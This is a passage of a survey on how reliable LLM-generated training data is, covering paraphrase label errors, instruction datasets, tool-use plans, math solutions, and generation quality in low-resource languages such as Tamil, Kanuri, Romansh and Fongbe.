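Arithmetic problems are close to the worst case for paraphrasing, because the label is the answer, and changing any number in the question usually changes the answer. The label for "Ana had 12 eggs and used 5, how many are left?" is 7. If a paraphrase changes the 12 to 10, the question reads just as well, but the stored answer is now wrong. In intent classification, a paraphrase can turn "transfer 50 dollars to my savings" into "transfer 500 dollars to my savings" and the label is still correct, because the transfer intent covers any amount.

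Singh, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, examined 400 paraphrases, two for each of 200 test questions. They used the paraphrases to check whether a model gives the same answer to a reworded question, not as training data, but the stored answer must stay correct in both uses. The questions were split equally among school word problems, yes-or-no questions, one-step sums and factual questions with numerical answers. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model from 2025, wrote the paraphrases under instructions to preserve every number and the correct answer.

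A program compared the numbers in each of the 400 paraphrases with those in the original and found a difference in 13 (3.25%). Singh and colleagues judged the quantities equivalent in all 13, as when "a decade" became "10 years". At least one of their examples is not exactly equivalent, since "triple digits" became "above 99", which also includes 1,000. But most of these changes appear harmless, so 3.25% is clearly not the share of paraphrases with a wrong answer.

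The program would also miss many real errors. It would pass a paraphrase that changed "three more than Tom" to "three times as many as Tom", because the numeral is the same even though the answer is different. It would also pass one that swapped who gave the apples and who received them. Nobody checked all 400 paraphrases for such errors, so the rate of wrong answers could be higher or lower than 3.25%.

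Some paraphrases preserve the answer but include a step of the solution. One question said that the writer had five pen pals and then stopped writing to two of them, and its paraphrase referred to "the remaining 3". The stored answer is still correct, but a model trained on the new version would not have to do the subtraction.

Six of the 400 paraphrases (1.5%) stopped mid-sentence because the set-up allowed at most 96 tokens (words or pieces of words). All six were among the 100 paraphrases of word problems, which were the longest questions, so the rate for long questions was 6%. A cut-off word problem is also more likely to be useless than a cut-off course review, because its question tends to come last.

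Repetition was far more common than either fault. For 138 of the 200 questions, the generator produced the same paraphrase twice, and for one-step sums this happened 96% of the time. There are few ways to reword "What is 8×6?", so asking for more paraphrases of such a question adds little.

### Whole documents with a new subject

A label can also stay correct when most of the content changes, as long as the method controls what changes. Shang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Preserving Document-Level Data Augmentation via Discourse Parsing*, rewrite whole documents to be about a different subject but keep the same structure. This is rewriting rather than paraphrasing, because the meaning is supposed to change.

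Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from 2024, does three of the four steps. It first links each sentence to an earlier one by a relation such as cause, contrast or explanation, and picks out the key phrases. It then replaces those phrases with others that fit a randomly chosen new topic, using the same replacement each time a phrase recurs. Finally, it writes a new document with the same number of sentences in the same order.

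The fourth step, transferring the labels, follows fixed rules. In the summarisation data, the label records which sentences of the document form its summary, for example 1 and 4, and the new document keeps the same sentence numbers. In the question-answering data, the answer is a phrase in the document. The same replacements apply to the document, the question and the answer, and a program then searches the new document for the new answer. Because a language model wrote the material these rules handle, a poor replacement or a badly written sentence can make the label wrong even if the rules work correctly.

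Shang and colleagues checked 100 rewritten examples for each task and judged the summary labels valid in 96 and the answers valid in 89. With samples of this size, the difference could just about be due to chance, but the different criteria are also a plausible reason for it. A summary label passed if the selected sentence still captured the main topic or an important aspect of the document, and several sentences may do that. An answer had to be supported by the new text and reasonably answer the new question, which is harder to satisfy by luck.

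In a separate sample of 200 documents in four languages, 81.5% kept their main relations between sentences (interval 76 to 87%). Some of the losses may have begun in the first step, since the model's relation labels matched those of Shang and colleagues for 71 to 81% of sentence pairs, depending on the language.

Labels therefore seem to survive more often than the structure the method is designed to protect. A document that loses a contrast between its third and fourth sentences can still have its most important sentence first. But the figures come from different samples, so they don't show how often a damaged structure led to a wrong label.

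### Comparing generators by a score

None of these checks ranks current generators, because each study used its own texts and standard. Javorek, Železný and colleagues (2026) compared several models on the same material in *Beyond a Single Reference*, but used an automatic score instead of human judges. They work on translating American Sign Language into written English. A signed sentence often has several good translations, but the datasets usually contain only one, so they asked each model for five paraphrases of that translation.

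Their score, an adapted version of ParaScore, rewards a paraphrase for staying close in meaning and for changing the wording:

$$\text{ParaScore} = \frac{S + 0.5 \times \min(D,\ 0.35)}{1.175}.$$

$S$ is a similarity score from a language model, with 1 for identical sentences. $D$ is the share of characters one must edit to turn one sentence into the other, and changes beyond 35% do not raise the overall score further. The models differed substantially on the overall score. Javorek and colleagues name GPT-4o-mini as the best in their results but GPT-4o in their discussion, so it is unclear which of these two models from 2024 scored highest.

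The score is a poor guide to error rates. An exact copy has $S = 1$ and $D = 0$, which gives 0.85, well above the 0.7 that Javorek and colleagues treat as a sign of a good paraphrase. A thoroughly reworded sentence scores higher than the copy only if its similarity exceeds 0.825. The comparison also excluded any response that did not contain exactly five lines, so a model that often returned refusals or comments could still score well on the rest. Falcon's worst failures in the banking study were of this kind.

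When a small Llama model was also given the preceding sentences from the same video, its scores fell. Javorek and colleagues suggest that the extra context encouraged looser rewriting, but the drop may reflect the scoring method more than the quality of the paraphrases. If the model used the context to replace "it" with "the engine", for example, the paraphrase would be correct and clearer but would score lower on similarity to the isolated sentence.

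The paraphrases also did not improve training, despite their high scores. A translation model trained only on the original translations scored 7.46 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. Using GPT-4o-mini's paraphrases as alternative targets lowered the score to 6.17 or 6.49, depending on the method. Because BLEU penalises wording that differs from the reference, Javorek and colleagues also scored the output against the paraphrases, but the model trained without them still scored higher. They suspect that having several targets for one signed sentence hindered training.

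### When rewriting is the safer choice

None of these studies had people check both rewriting and label-conditioned generation on the same task with the same generator, but the rates are far apart. Annotators found the requested sentiment for only 38% of the labels in the synthetic course reviews, whereas strict readers accepted more than 90% of the paraphrases in the checks from 2026. Much of this gap is probably because rewriting is easier. The source text already has the right property and the model only has to preserve it, whereas a model that starts from a label has to create the property, often while following other instructions that conflict with it.

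Rewriting is therefore the safer choice when the original labels are reliable and describe something broad, such as a topic or an intent, that small changes of wording are unlikely to alter. It loses much of this advantage when the label depends on tone, as in hate speech. When the answer depends on exact quantities, both the answer and the wording need to be checked.

The drawback is a narrower training set. The thousands of banking paraphrases all express the same 30 requests, and rewording can't add a request that the originals lack. ChatGPT also avoided slang and left names as they were, whereas the crowd workers made changes such as "NY" to "New York". ChatGPT used more distinct words than the workers (1,218 against 946 in the plain condition), but a larger vocabulary for the same requests doesn't cover new situations.

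There is a similar trade-off between staying close to the original and adding variety. *Backtranslation and paraphrasing in the LLM era?* compared the two methods on comments labelled with emotions. Paraphrases from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shared just under a fifth of their distinct words with the originals and scored about 0.7 on an automatic measure of similarity. Back-translation with DeepL, a translation service, kept about half of the words and scored 0.87. Staying closer to the original did not clearly hurt. On the five rarest emotions, classifiers did better when trained with the DeepL texts than with nearly any of the paraphrase sets. Repeating the original comments five times also matched or beat most of the paraphrase sets, which suggests that some of the benefit attributed to paraphrasing comes from giving rare classes more weight.

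Rewriting also copies any mistake in the original labels. If one of the 30 banking requests had the wrong intent label, all 195 of its paraphrases in a condition, or 3.3% of the set, would inherit the error. A reader who only compared each paraphrase with its original would miss the error, so the original labels need checking before the rewriting starts.

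## Human checks of generated instructions, questions and answers

A generator that writes complete training examples for an assistant has to supply an instruction, often an input for the instruction to work on, and an answer. The instruction might be "Sort these numbers from smallest to largest", the input "7, 2, 5" and the answer "2, 5, 7". The instruction may ask for something impossible, the input may be missing or of the wrong kind, and the answer may be wrong. The generator usually writes the answer last, so a bad instruction or input may leave it with no right answer to give.

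### How errors cluster

Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, introduced a method that several later projects adapted. They wrote 175 tasks by hand and used them as seed examples for the original GPT-3, a model from 2020 with no training in following instructions. Each prompt contained eight instructions, six written by people and two by the model, and the model continued the list. It then wrote an answer for each task, along with an input if the task needed one. For classification tasks, it wrote the possible labels first and then an input for each, because inputs written first tended to fit the same label. For example, when it wrote inputs first for a task about detecting grammatical errors, it usually wrote correct sentences. Simple rules removed near-copies and obvious failures, which left 82,439 examples for 52,445 instructions.

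One member of the team judged a random sample of 200 examples:

| Part of the example | Valid |
|---|---|
| Instruction describes a real task | 92% |
| Input suits the instruction | 79% |
| Answer is correct and acceptable | 58% |
| All three | 54% |

If errors in the three fields were independent, the share of fully valid examples would be

$$0.92 \times 0.79 \times 0.58 = 0.42.$$

All fields were valid in 54% of the examples, 12 points more than if errors in different fields were independent, so the errors cluster in the same examples. The share could not have exceeded 58%, because only 58% of the examples had a correct answer. Only 4% had a correct answer but a fault in another field.

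The rates also imply that answers were correct much more often when the instruction and input were both valid. Both were valid in at least 71% of examples (92 + 79 − 100) and at most 79%. Between 68 and 76% of the answers in those examples were correct, compared with 14 to 19% in the rest.

This is partly because GPT-3 lacked the material it needed. One instruction asked which of several job candidates had the highest salary, but the input listed numbered answers to interview questions and no salaries. GPT-3 answered "Highest salary". It is also because the checker judged each answer as a response to its instruction and input, and hardly anything counts as a correct response to nonsense. In one of the exceptions, the instruction asked for an author's attitude to part-time work without supplying any text, so GPT-3 made up a paragraph in the answer field and described the attitude in it. The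 checker rejected the input but accepted the answer.

Faulty examples are easier to find when errors cluster in the same examples. Of the 92 faulty examples in the sample, 84 had a wrong answer, so a reader who checked only the answers would have caught 91% of them. The wrong sentiments in the synthetic course reviews, by contrast, were spread almost as if they were independent. Bad instructions and inputs explain only some of the wrong answers, since between 40 and 60% of these answers belonged to examples with a valid instruction and input, where GPT-3 failed at a reasonable task.

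The standard was fairly lenient. One of the examples that Wang and colleagues print as valid in every field is a guide to tying shoelaces in which the lace is wrapped around the shoe several times and the loose end is tucked in. A stricter reader would have judged fewer than 54% of the examples fully valid, and even by the original standard the interval runs from 47 to 61%.

### Missing inputs and single right answers

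Examples that need an input have one more field that can go wrong than examples that don't. *Ensemble-Instruct* (Lee, Sultan and colleagues, 2023) compared the two kinds while adapting the method to open models with about 20 billion parameters, roughly a ninth of GPT-3's size. UL2 and GPT-NeoXT-Chat wrote the examples, and two other models answered each task again. An example was kept only if all three answers shared some wording. One-word answers therefore had to match, but long answers could pass by sharing a few common words.

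One member of the team read 140 of the surviving examples. Of the 100 without an input, 77 were good, 14 bad and 9 doubtful. Of the 40 with an input, 22 were good (55%), 15 bad and 3 doubtful. The 22-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the samples are small, so the true gap could be anywhere from about 4 to 40 points. The overall rate of 71% slightly overstates the dataset's quality, because examples with an input make up about half of the dataset but only 40 of the 140 checked. Weighting the two kinds equally gives 66%.

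Many more examples with inputs failed before anyone read them. In a test with 100 instructions per model, Falcon-40B produced a valid input and answer for 72, GPT-NeoXT-Chat for 40 and Flan-UL2 for none.

Some of the seed examples were faulty too. In one that Wang and colleagues used in their prompts, the task is to list all the country names in a paragraph about a James Bond novel, and the answer wrongly includes "English", "British", "German" and "Chinese". Lee and colleagues reused the example a year later with the same answer. One bad seed example probably did little harm among many, but a generator that imitates it will make the same kind of mistake.

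An input also tends to narrow the range of acceptable answers. Many answers would do for "Which exercises are best for reducing belly fat at home?", but a given list of numbers has only one correct order. Das, de Langis and colleagues (2024), in *Under the Surface*, examined this difference in 800 examples, 200 from each of four public datasets. Two of the datasets, Unnatural Instructions and Self-Instruct, date from 2022 and came from models of the GPT-3 generation. The other two were a cleaned version of Alpaca, which GPT-3.5 wrote, and GPT-4-LLM, which GPT-4 wrote. Das and colleagues sorted the faults into four types:

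| Fault | Example | Dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Incomprehensible instruction | Asks for a description of a figure in a photo, but there is no photo | Cleaned Alpaca |
| Inconsistent input | Asks which sentences refute a statement, but supplies only one sentence about the Amazon rainforest | GPT-4-LLM |
| Inconsistent output | Asks which countries share a border, one per line, and answers "(a)" | Self-Instruct |
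| Incorrect output | Asks whether keys could have been on top of a car while their owners swam, and answers "No" | Unnatural Instructions |

The answers in the photo and rainforest examples are reasonable, because they point out that something is missing. Das and colleagues still count both examples as faulty, because the instructions call for the missing material. In the part-time work example, GPT-3 had filled the gap with an invented paragraph instead of pointing it out.

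About half of the examples from Unnatural Instructions and Self-Instruct had a fault. Wang and colleagues found a similar rate for Self-Instruct, 46%, in a different sample, so their figure is less likely to have depended on one unusual reader.

Tasks with a specific, objective answer had faults more often than exploratory or creative ones. Such tasks may be harder for the generator because there are fewer ways to be right. Their errors may also be easier to see, since a reader can check whether a list is in order but has little reason to call a short story incorrect. Both probably contribute, but the annotations cannot show how much each does. Das and colleagues were concerned that models trained on such data would do badly at factual tasks, and after the annotation they trained models on deliberately corrupted answers.

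### Format, fluency and tool calls

Checks of GPT-4's output found fewer gross failures, but the criteria were also different. In *Rapidly Developing High-quality Instruction Data and Evaluation Benchmark for Large Language Models*, Sun, Wan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 translate the same 175 seed tasks into Japanese, and two native speakers corrected the translations. GPT-4 (the June 2023 version) then wrote 52,000 new examples directly in Japanese.

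Sun and colleagues read 100 of the generated examples and rated 67 as high quality. Another 27 contained incorrect or unnatural language. For example, one instruction used a stiff phrase meaning "a valid sequence of commands" where a Japanese speaker would say "appropriate instructions". The other six had format errors, a category that included answers that did not follow the instruction. One task asked for a sentence with parallel structure, but the answer repeated the original almost word for word.

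They chose not to check whether the answers were factually correct, because they held that instruction data should teach a model to follow instructions, not supply it with facts. A fluent answer with a wrong date could therefore count as high quality. The six format violations (interval 3 to 12%) are not comparable with the 42% of wrong answers in Self-Instruct, nor is the 67% comparable with the 54%.

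When an assistant uses tools, its answer is a plan that an outside program has to carry out, so small errors matter more. *TaskBench* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to generate such plans for testing models, though the method would also suit training. As in label-conditioned generation, the outline of the answer came before the text. A program first chose the tools and the links between them, for example a speech recogniser whose output goes to a grammar checker. GPT-4 then wrote a request that would need those tools and filled in the details of the plan.

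Greenstein, Karnin and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents*, also generate the tool call before the request, because they found that the two agree better in this order. When an example contained several calls, diversifying the details of every call produced too many implausible combinations, so they diversify only one call and have the model fill in the others to match.

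Shen and colleagues found errors in 18 of 148 examples, or 12% (interval 7 to 17%), even though automatic checks had already compared the plans with the chosen tools. Some errors were in the requests, such as one that asked for a summary of "a long text" without including it. Others were in the plans. One request was to find articles, analyse their sentiment and translate any not in English, but the plan sent the result of the sentiment analysis to the translator instead of the articles.

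The same dataset looks worse on a scale of 1 to 5, where three experts gave 50 examples an average of 3.66 for how well the plan fulfilled the request. Examples in which GPT-4 chose the tools itself scored almost the same (3.64), but the experts rated their requests as far simpler (2.01 against 4.01). Choosing the tools first therefore made the tasks harder without a visible loss of accuracy.

### Office tasks with real files

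A more recent check, in *Agent-R²* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covered much larger generated tasks, which were office work such as writing a report from several spreadsheets. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus derived a realistic work process from a web text, searched for suitable public files, and wrote a request and a detailed marking scheme. Claude Opus 4.5 then did the work, and its result became the reference answer.

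Of 10,000 web texts, about 2,200 did not yield a usable work process. A further 3,800 dropped out during the search for files, which left about 4,000 tasks. Pan and colleagues inspected 100 of these by hand:

| Property | Share |
|---|---|
| Request fully matches the intended work process | 86% |
| Attached files are consistent with each other | 95% |
| Task can be completed from the request and files | 85% |
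| Items in the marking schemes are valid | 99.8% |

The other 14 requests partly matched their work process. Some left out or changed a required document, and others replaced a causal analysis with simple descriptive calculations. A partial match is a milder fault than a wrong answer, because the request can still be a good training task. The 15 tasks that could not be completed as written are a more serious problem. One task's files were inconsistent because they combined specifications for graphics processors with data on purpose-built Bitcoin miners.

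Only two items in the marking schemes were wrong, both because of a miscalculated number. The schemes average about 15 items each, so the 99.8% figure is based on about 1,500 items. At most two of the 100 tasks had a wrong item in their marking schemes.

Pan and colleagues do not report how many tasks passed every test. Based on the rates for the first three properties, the share could be anywhere from 66 to 85%. It would be 69% if the faults were independent, and closer to 85% if they tended to occur in the same tasks, as in Self-Instruct. Such overlap is plausible because files that contradict each other can also make a task impossible. The inspection also covered the layout of the finished documents but produced no rate for the correctness of their content. A model had compared the documents with the marking schemes.

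### Sound questions and wrong answers

In mathematics, a question and its answer can differ greatly in quality. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) is a collection of research-level problems that AI agents helped to assemble. Four doctoral students in mathematics rated problem statements from it on five points, such as clear notation and a clear goal. On each point, 93% to 99% of the statements received the top mark. The students chose problems they felt familiar enough to review, which may have favoured the clearer ones.

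Two models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then judged 1,000 generated solutions and accepted only 4.3% and 3.7% as correct. No person checked those verdicts in the same way, and the judges disagreed more on another mathematics dataset, where one accepted 92% of solutions and the other 78%. Still, no plausible error by the judges would turn 4% into a high rate, so checking only the questions would have given a misleading picture of this dataset.

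Solutions to more ordinary problems are much more reliable. For *Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning with Diverse Solving Perspective* (2025), five annotators marked 1,000 generated solutions to problems that include an image. The average correctness score was 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1, so about 18% were wrong if each solution was marked simply right or wrong. The sample is unusually large, so the sampling margin is only about 2 percentage points.

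A narrower task can produce an even higher rate. *FormalRx* (2026) covers mathematical statements in a formal language that contain errors, and labels each example with one of 28 known error types. A hand check found the right label on 196 of 200 examples (98%). Most of the disagreements concerned neighbouring types. But the sample had only about seven examples per type, so it could easily miss a type that the generator often gets wrong.

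Generated questions can also be ambiguous even when their facts are right. Ambiguity was the most common problem in the medical data of Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues, where the clinician marked 10 of the 60 items as ambiguous, six as having factual errors, four as having unsafe recommendations and four as having invented information. Among the exam-style questions, the clinician marked seven as ambiguous but rejected only six in total, so at least one ambiguous question passed.

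When an example includes the steps between question and answer, those steps can be faulty even if the answer is correct. The data for *VGR-Searcher* (2026) consists of recorded searches in which a model looks up pages and images before answering. An automatic check of 3,609 searches with correct final answers flagged up to 40% for faults such as empty queries or references to images that did not exist. A reader who judged only the final answers would have accepted these searches. Detecting and retrying faulty steps during generation reduced the flagged share to 9.8%.

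### Why the rates do not form a trend

The main checks, in order of date, appear to show steady improvement:

| Study | Generator | Examples read | Requirement | Share that met it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 2022 | GPT-3 | 200 | Every field valid | 54% |
| Lee and colleagues, 2023, no input | UL2, GPT-NeoXT-Chat | 100 | Complete, coherent and free of errors | 77% |
| Lee and colleagues, 2023, with input | UL2, GPT-NeoXT-Chat | 40 | Same | 55% |
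| Shen and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-4 | 148 | No error in request or plan | 88% |
| Sun and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-4 | 100 | Right format and fluent Japanese | 67% |
| Pan and colleagues, 2026 | Qwen3.6-Plus | 100 | Request fully matches the work process | 86% |

Some of the improvement is surely real, because GPT-3 had no training in following instructions and every current generator has. But the table cannot show how much, because the tasks also became much harder. GPT-3's answers averaged 19 words, whereas a task in *Agent-R²* comes with two or three files and took Claude Opus 4.5 an average of 18 steps. Generators may therefore have kept improving after 2023, even though the two highest rates are almost the same and three years apart.

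The two studies also filtered their data differently. Wang and colleagues removed little beyond near-copies and obvious failures, so their 54% roughly measures the generator's unfiltered output. Pan and colleagues discarded 60% of their starting material before anyone read a task, so their 86% reflects the whole pipeline.

The standards vary even more. A teacher might reject questions that every reader in the table would accept. In *Enhancing Student Learning with LLM-Generated Retrieval Practice Questions* (2025), about two thirds of the multiple-choice questions generated for data science courses fell short of what the teachers wanted. Some contained mistakes, but others were trivial or had wrong options that were too easy to rule out. These questions were for students, but a developer who wants hard training examples could reasonably apply the same standard.

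Comparisons within a single study are better evidence because the readers and the standard stay the same. Das and colleagues reported fault rates near 50% only for the two datasets from the GPT-3 generation, although one of the two newer datasets had already been cleaned. Sun and colleagues also read 100 examples from a Japanese translation of Alpaca, the GPT-3.5 dataset, and found 30 format violations, compared with six in GPT-4's own Japanese. The counts of examples with poor language were nearly the same (28 and 27), but they included only examples without a format violation. Among those, poor language affected 40% of the translated examples and 29% of GPT-4's, a difference that could still be due to chance. The comparison favours GPT-4, but the Alpaca data had also been machine-translated, which can introduce errors.

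## Comparisons between languages

Most of the rates so far come from English text and may not hold for a training set in Swahili or Tamil. Several studies have tested this by giving a generator the same task in different languages. All of them used different raters for each language, so stricter rating may explain part of any gap between two languages.

### One commonsense task in five languages

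*LLM-powered Data Augmentation for Enhanced Crosslingual Performance* (Whitehouse, Choudhury and Aji, 2023) used ChatGPT and GPT-4 to write new examples for XCOPA, a multilingual test of commonsense reasoning. Each example has a premise and two possible causes or results, and the label marks the more plausible one. For the premise "The man wanted to save money", the more plausible result is that he cut back on frivolous purchases. The prompts included real examples in the target language, and each model wrote about 3,600 new ones per language.

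Two native speakers per language read 50 examples from each model in English, Indonesian, Chinese, Swahili and Tamil. The examples were mixed with originals and machine translations, and the raters did not know which was which. Whitehouse and colleagues had picked the four languages other than English as extremes, because ChatGPT's data had helped downstream models most in Indonesian and Chinese and least in Swahili and Tamil.

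In every language except Tamil, the raters found both models' texts more natural than the originals. Outside English, this standard is easy to beat because the originals are translations from English, and a native speaker confirmed that the Indonesian ones were not fluent. In Tamil, the raters could not understand most of the generated examples. Language experts named three main faults: redundant words (comparable to "I will retry to try it again"), verb agreement errors, and uncommon words that did not fit the context.

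Even texts that read naturally could have bad labels. ChatGPT often wrote two equally plausible options, leaving no right answer, and in Swahili it more often marked the less plausible option as correct. GPT-4's labels were about as sound as the original labels. The raters judged the logic of a text only if they could understand it, so the rate of wrong labels in most of the Tamil data is unknown.

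### Why garbled Tamil still helped

Whitehouse and colleagues trained three multilingual models on 400 original English examples, with or without generated examples, and tested them on 500 Tamil questions. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Generated examples added | mBERT | XLM-R Base | XLM-R Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.4% | 53.4% | 62.0% |
| ChatGPT, in English | 50.4% | 60.4% | 67.8% |
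| ChatGPT, in Tamil | 53.6% | 56.4% | 55.4% |
| GPT-4, in English | 54.0% | 63.8% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4, in Tamil | 53.4% | 61.2% | 73.8% |

Training on GPT-4's Tamil examples, most of which were unintelligible, raised the score of the largest model, XLM-R Large, by almost 12 points. Whitehouse and colleagues estimate that about 360 of the 3,600 examples were sound, and suggest that these alone might account for the gain. As a partial test, they trained the models on just five sound examples. This produced half of the full improvement for mBERT, but only 15% for XLM-R Base and 3% for XLM-R Large. Even the mBERT result is weak evidence, because half of its 5-point gain is only about 12 questions, which could be due to chance.

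In the English rows of the table, GPT-4's English examples raised the Tamil scores about as much as its Tamil examples did. This suggests a simpler explanation, that much of the gain may have come from learning what the task requires, which does not take good Tamil. The faults the experts named could also leave many key words intact, since a clumsy sentence with the wrong verb ending can still connect saving money with spending less.

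ChatGPT's Tamil data, however, lowered XLM-R Large's score to 55.4%, 12 points below its score with ChatGPT's English data. Raters found most of the Tamil from both generators unintelligible, so the naturalness ratings cannot explain why one set helped and the other did harm. The weaker logic of ChatGPT's examples may be the reason, but nobody tested this.

### Newer models

The Tamil result is from 2023, and later evidence suggests that it no longer holds for every model. In *BhashaKritika*, Manoj, Rachamalla and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate several open models before generating a large corpus in ten Indian languages. To write directly in Tamil, the researchers chose Krutrim-2, their own company's model, and Google's Gemma-3, but not Meta's LLaMA-3.3 70B. For Kannada, they chose no model to write directly and instead had Krutrim-2 write in English and then translate. The selection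 shows that the chosen models' Tamil was good enough to use, but it doesn't give an error rate.

Ratings for related data are high. For *UPDESH*, Chitale, Gumma and colleagues (2025) used Qwen3-235B, an open model from the same year, to write questions and answers based on Wikipedia pages. Native speakers of five Indian languages gave the lowest of three grades in 27 of 10,000 ratings. The languages included Malayalam, a close relative of Tamil, but not Tamil. Some of the ratings were for toxic content, which harmless prompts rarely produce, so the total may somewhat overstate the quality of the texts. None of these checks repeated the 2023 test, so there is no newer Tamil figure to compare with it.

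The gaps remain large for rarer languages in 2026. In *Text Generation in Low-Resource Languages Using Human-Curated Vocabularies*, Sinanta, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2026) used three inexpensive current models to generate short texts in six Southeast Asian languages, and two native speakers per language rated fluency from 1 to 5. Sentences of 15 words generated from a plain prompt averaged 4.95 in Indonesian but 1.66 in Hitu, a small language of eastern Indonesia.

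The choice of model can matter as much as the language, as it did for ChatGPT and Falcon in English paraphrasing. In Acehnese, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 4.65 on the same task, GPT-5.4 Mini 2.77 and Claude Haiku 4.5 1.13. A very low score can also mean that the model declined to write in the language. When asked for text in Hitu, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied in English that it did not know the language well enough, and such replies score 1 under the rating rules. Developers can filter out English refusals far more easily than fluent-looking sentences of invented words.

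### Fluent text in the wrong language

A generator may also write well but in the wrong language, usually a larger neighbouring language. DeRenzi, Dixon and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Voice Data for Automatic Speech Recognition in African Languages*, used one prompt for ten languages and had linguists rate readability from 1 to 7. At least one model averaged above 5 in eight of the languages, but the averages were below 4 in the other two, Kanuri and Kinande.

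Ten linguists then rated the same 400 Kanuri sentences, 100 from each of four models. Seven gave GPT-4o an average of 1.4 or less, but three ranked it first, and two of those three gave it averages of at least 6.6. The lead reviewer explained that GPT-4o had written good Hausa instead of Kanuri. Such sentences are out of scope rather than garbled, and a rater who looks only at fluency will accept them. Most of the other languages had only two or three raters. With so few, the Kanuri average would have depended heavily on who took part.

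Chitale and colleagues saw the same failure in translations from English into Assamese, where the generator often produced Bengali, which uses almost the same script. A language identification program can remove many such texts, but it must be able to distinguish the two languages.

### Choosing which side of a translation to generate

Romansh, a minority language in Switzerland with 40,000 to 60,000 speakers, has six written varieties that are often mutually unintelligible. Vamvas, Pérez Prat and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Asymmetry in LLMs as a Data Augmentation Factor*, used Gemini 2.5 Flash to create pairs of German and Romansh texts for training a smaller translation model. They compared pairs in which Gemini translated real German text into Romansh with pairs in which it translated real Romansh text into German.

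The BLEU scores below are for translating German into Romansh. Sutsilvan is the variety with the fewest speakers.

| Training data | Average | Sutsilvan |
|---|---|---|
| Real pairs only | 29.2 | 29.2 |
| Plus German text translated into Romansh | 26.6 to 26.8 | 12.1 to 12.4 |
| Plus Romansh text translated into German | 42.5 | 40.6 |

Adding Romansh text generated by Gemini made the model worse on average, and much worse in the Sutsilvan variety. An automatic classifier identified only 17% of the texts requested in Sutsilvan as Sutsilvan. Before training, Vamvas and colleagues relabelled each text with the variety that the classifier detected, but relabelling could not correct the wording. Only 58 to 59% of the words in the texts requested in Sutsilvan were in a Sutsilvan dictionary, compared with 88.5% in real text.

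Generating the German side works better because the translation model then learns to produce Romansh from real Romansh text, and awkward German in the input does less damage. The same data also gave the best of the trained models for translating Romansh into German, even though that model has to imitate Gemini's German. This is probably because Gemini makes fewer errors of meaning when it translates from Romansh than into it.

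Seventeen native speakers compared the resulting model with the newer Gemini 3 Pro. They rated the trained model's segments as more fluent in 63% of comparisons and Gemini's in 15%, and the rest were ties. They were instructed to mark down text in the wrong variety of Romansh, so these ratings also measure whether the system wrote the requested variety. The raters did not see output from the model trained on Gemini's Romansh, so their judgments show that the better method produces a good translator, but the two methods were compared only by automatic scores.

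A developer can therefore have the model generate text in the language it knows well and pair it with real text in the rare language. This requires a supply of real rare-language text, and Vamvas and colleagues had about 140 million words.

### Entities and word classes in Hausa and Fongbe

Hausa has about 58 million speakers in West Africa, and Fongbe has about 2.3 million, mainly in Benin. Earlier work had found that language models handle Hausa much better than Fongbe. *When Does Data Augmentation Help?* tested whether generated training data is therefore more useful for Hausa, using two tasks in which a model labels every word. Entity recognition involves marking dates and the names of people, places and organisations, and part-of-speech tagging involves marking each word as a noun, verb and so on.

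Gemini 2.5 Flash generated new labelled sentences after being given five real ones. For comparison, the translation model NLLB-200 back-translated real sentences through English, and a program copied each label to the word in the corresponding position. Both methods added about 500 sentences per task, except in Hausa entity recognition.

| Task and language | Real data only | With back-translation | With Gemini |
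|---|---|---|---|
| Entities, Hausa (F1) | 85.05 | 84.98 | 84.81 |
| Entities, Fongbe (F1) | 84.17 | 84.18 | 82.36 |
| Parts of speech, Hausa (accuracy) | 91.86 | 92.03 | 91.81 |
| Parts of speech, Fongbe (accuracy) | 85.42 | 85.07 | 85.75 |

Gemini's Fongbe data lowered the entity score by 1.81 points and raised the part-of-speech score by 0.33. Gemini wrote the data for the two tasks in response to separate prompts, although the study describes the result as the same synthetic data having opposite effects. The part-of-speech gain is weak evidence because it is small and based on two training runs.

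The loss is more convincing. In Hausa entity recognition, Gemini added only about two sentences to 5,716 real ones, yet the score moved by 0.24 points, which suggests roughly how much it varies by chance. The study attributes the missing sentences to failed generation, but back-translation also added just two, so the cause may be the pipeline that both methods share. Either way, the Hausa entity results cannot show whether better generation helps.

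A hand check of 50 Fongbe sentences per task suggests why the results differed. Entity labels distinguish the first word of a name from the words that continue it. In about 30% of the entity sentences, the labels were inconsistent, for example because a word was labelled as continuing a place name when no word before it was labelled as the start. In the part-of-speech sentences, more than 80% of the labels were plausible.

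Fongbe also uses accent marks for tone, and the same letters can mean "harvest", "build" or "neck" depending on the tone. These marks were missing or misplaced on names in about 60% of the entity sentences, and tone errors affected about 55% of the part-of-speech sentences. Since the rates are similar, tone errors alone are unlikely to explain the different results. A noun with the wrong accent is still a noun, but training on wrong name boundaries leads the model to repeat them. A simple program could have caught names labelled as continuing without a labelled beginning, but the study did not filter the generated sentences for quality.

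### Measured and suggested causes

The usual explanation for poor text in rare languages is that the generator's training data contained little of them. The ratings broadly fit this, but companies rarely publish their training data, so researchers have to infer how much of it is in a given language. The number of speakers is a poor guide. DeRenzi and colleagues got readable text in Dholuo, with about 5 million speakers, but not in Kanuri, with nearly 10 million. When they trained GPT-4o further on 5,000 Kanuri-English sentence pairs, the readability of its text fell from 1.55 to 1.18 out of 7. This shows that a little extra training data may not help, but it does not refute the explanation, since 5,000 pairs are very few.

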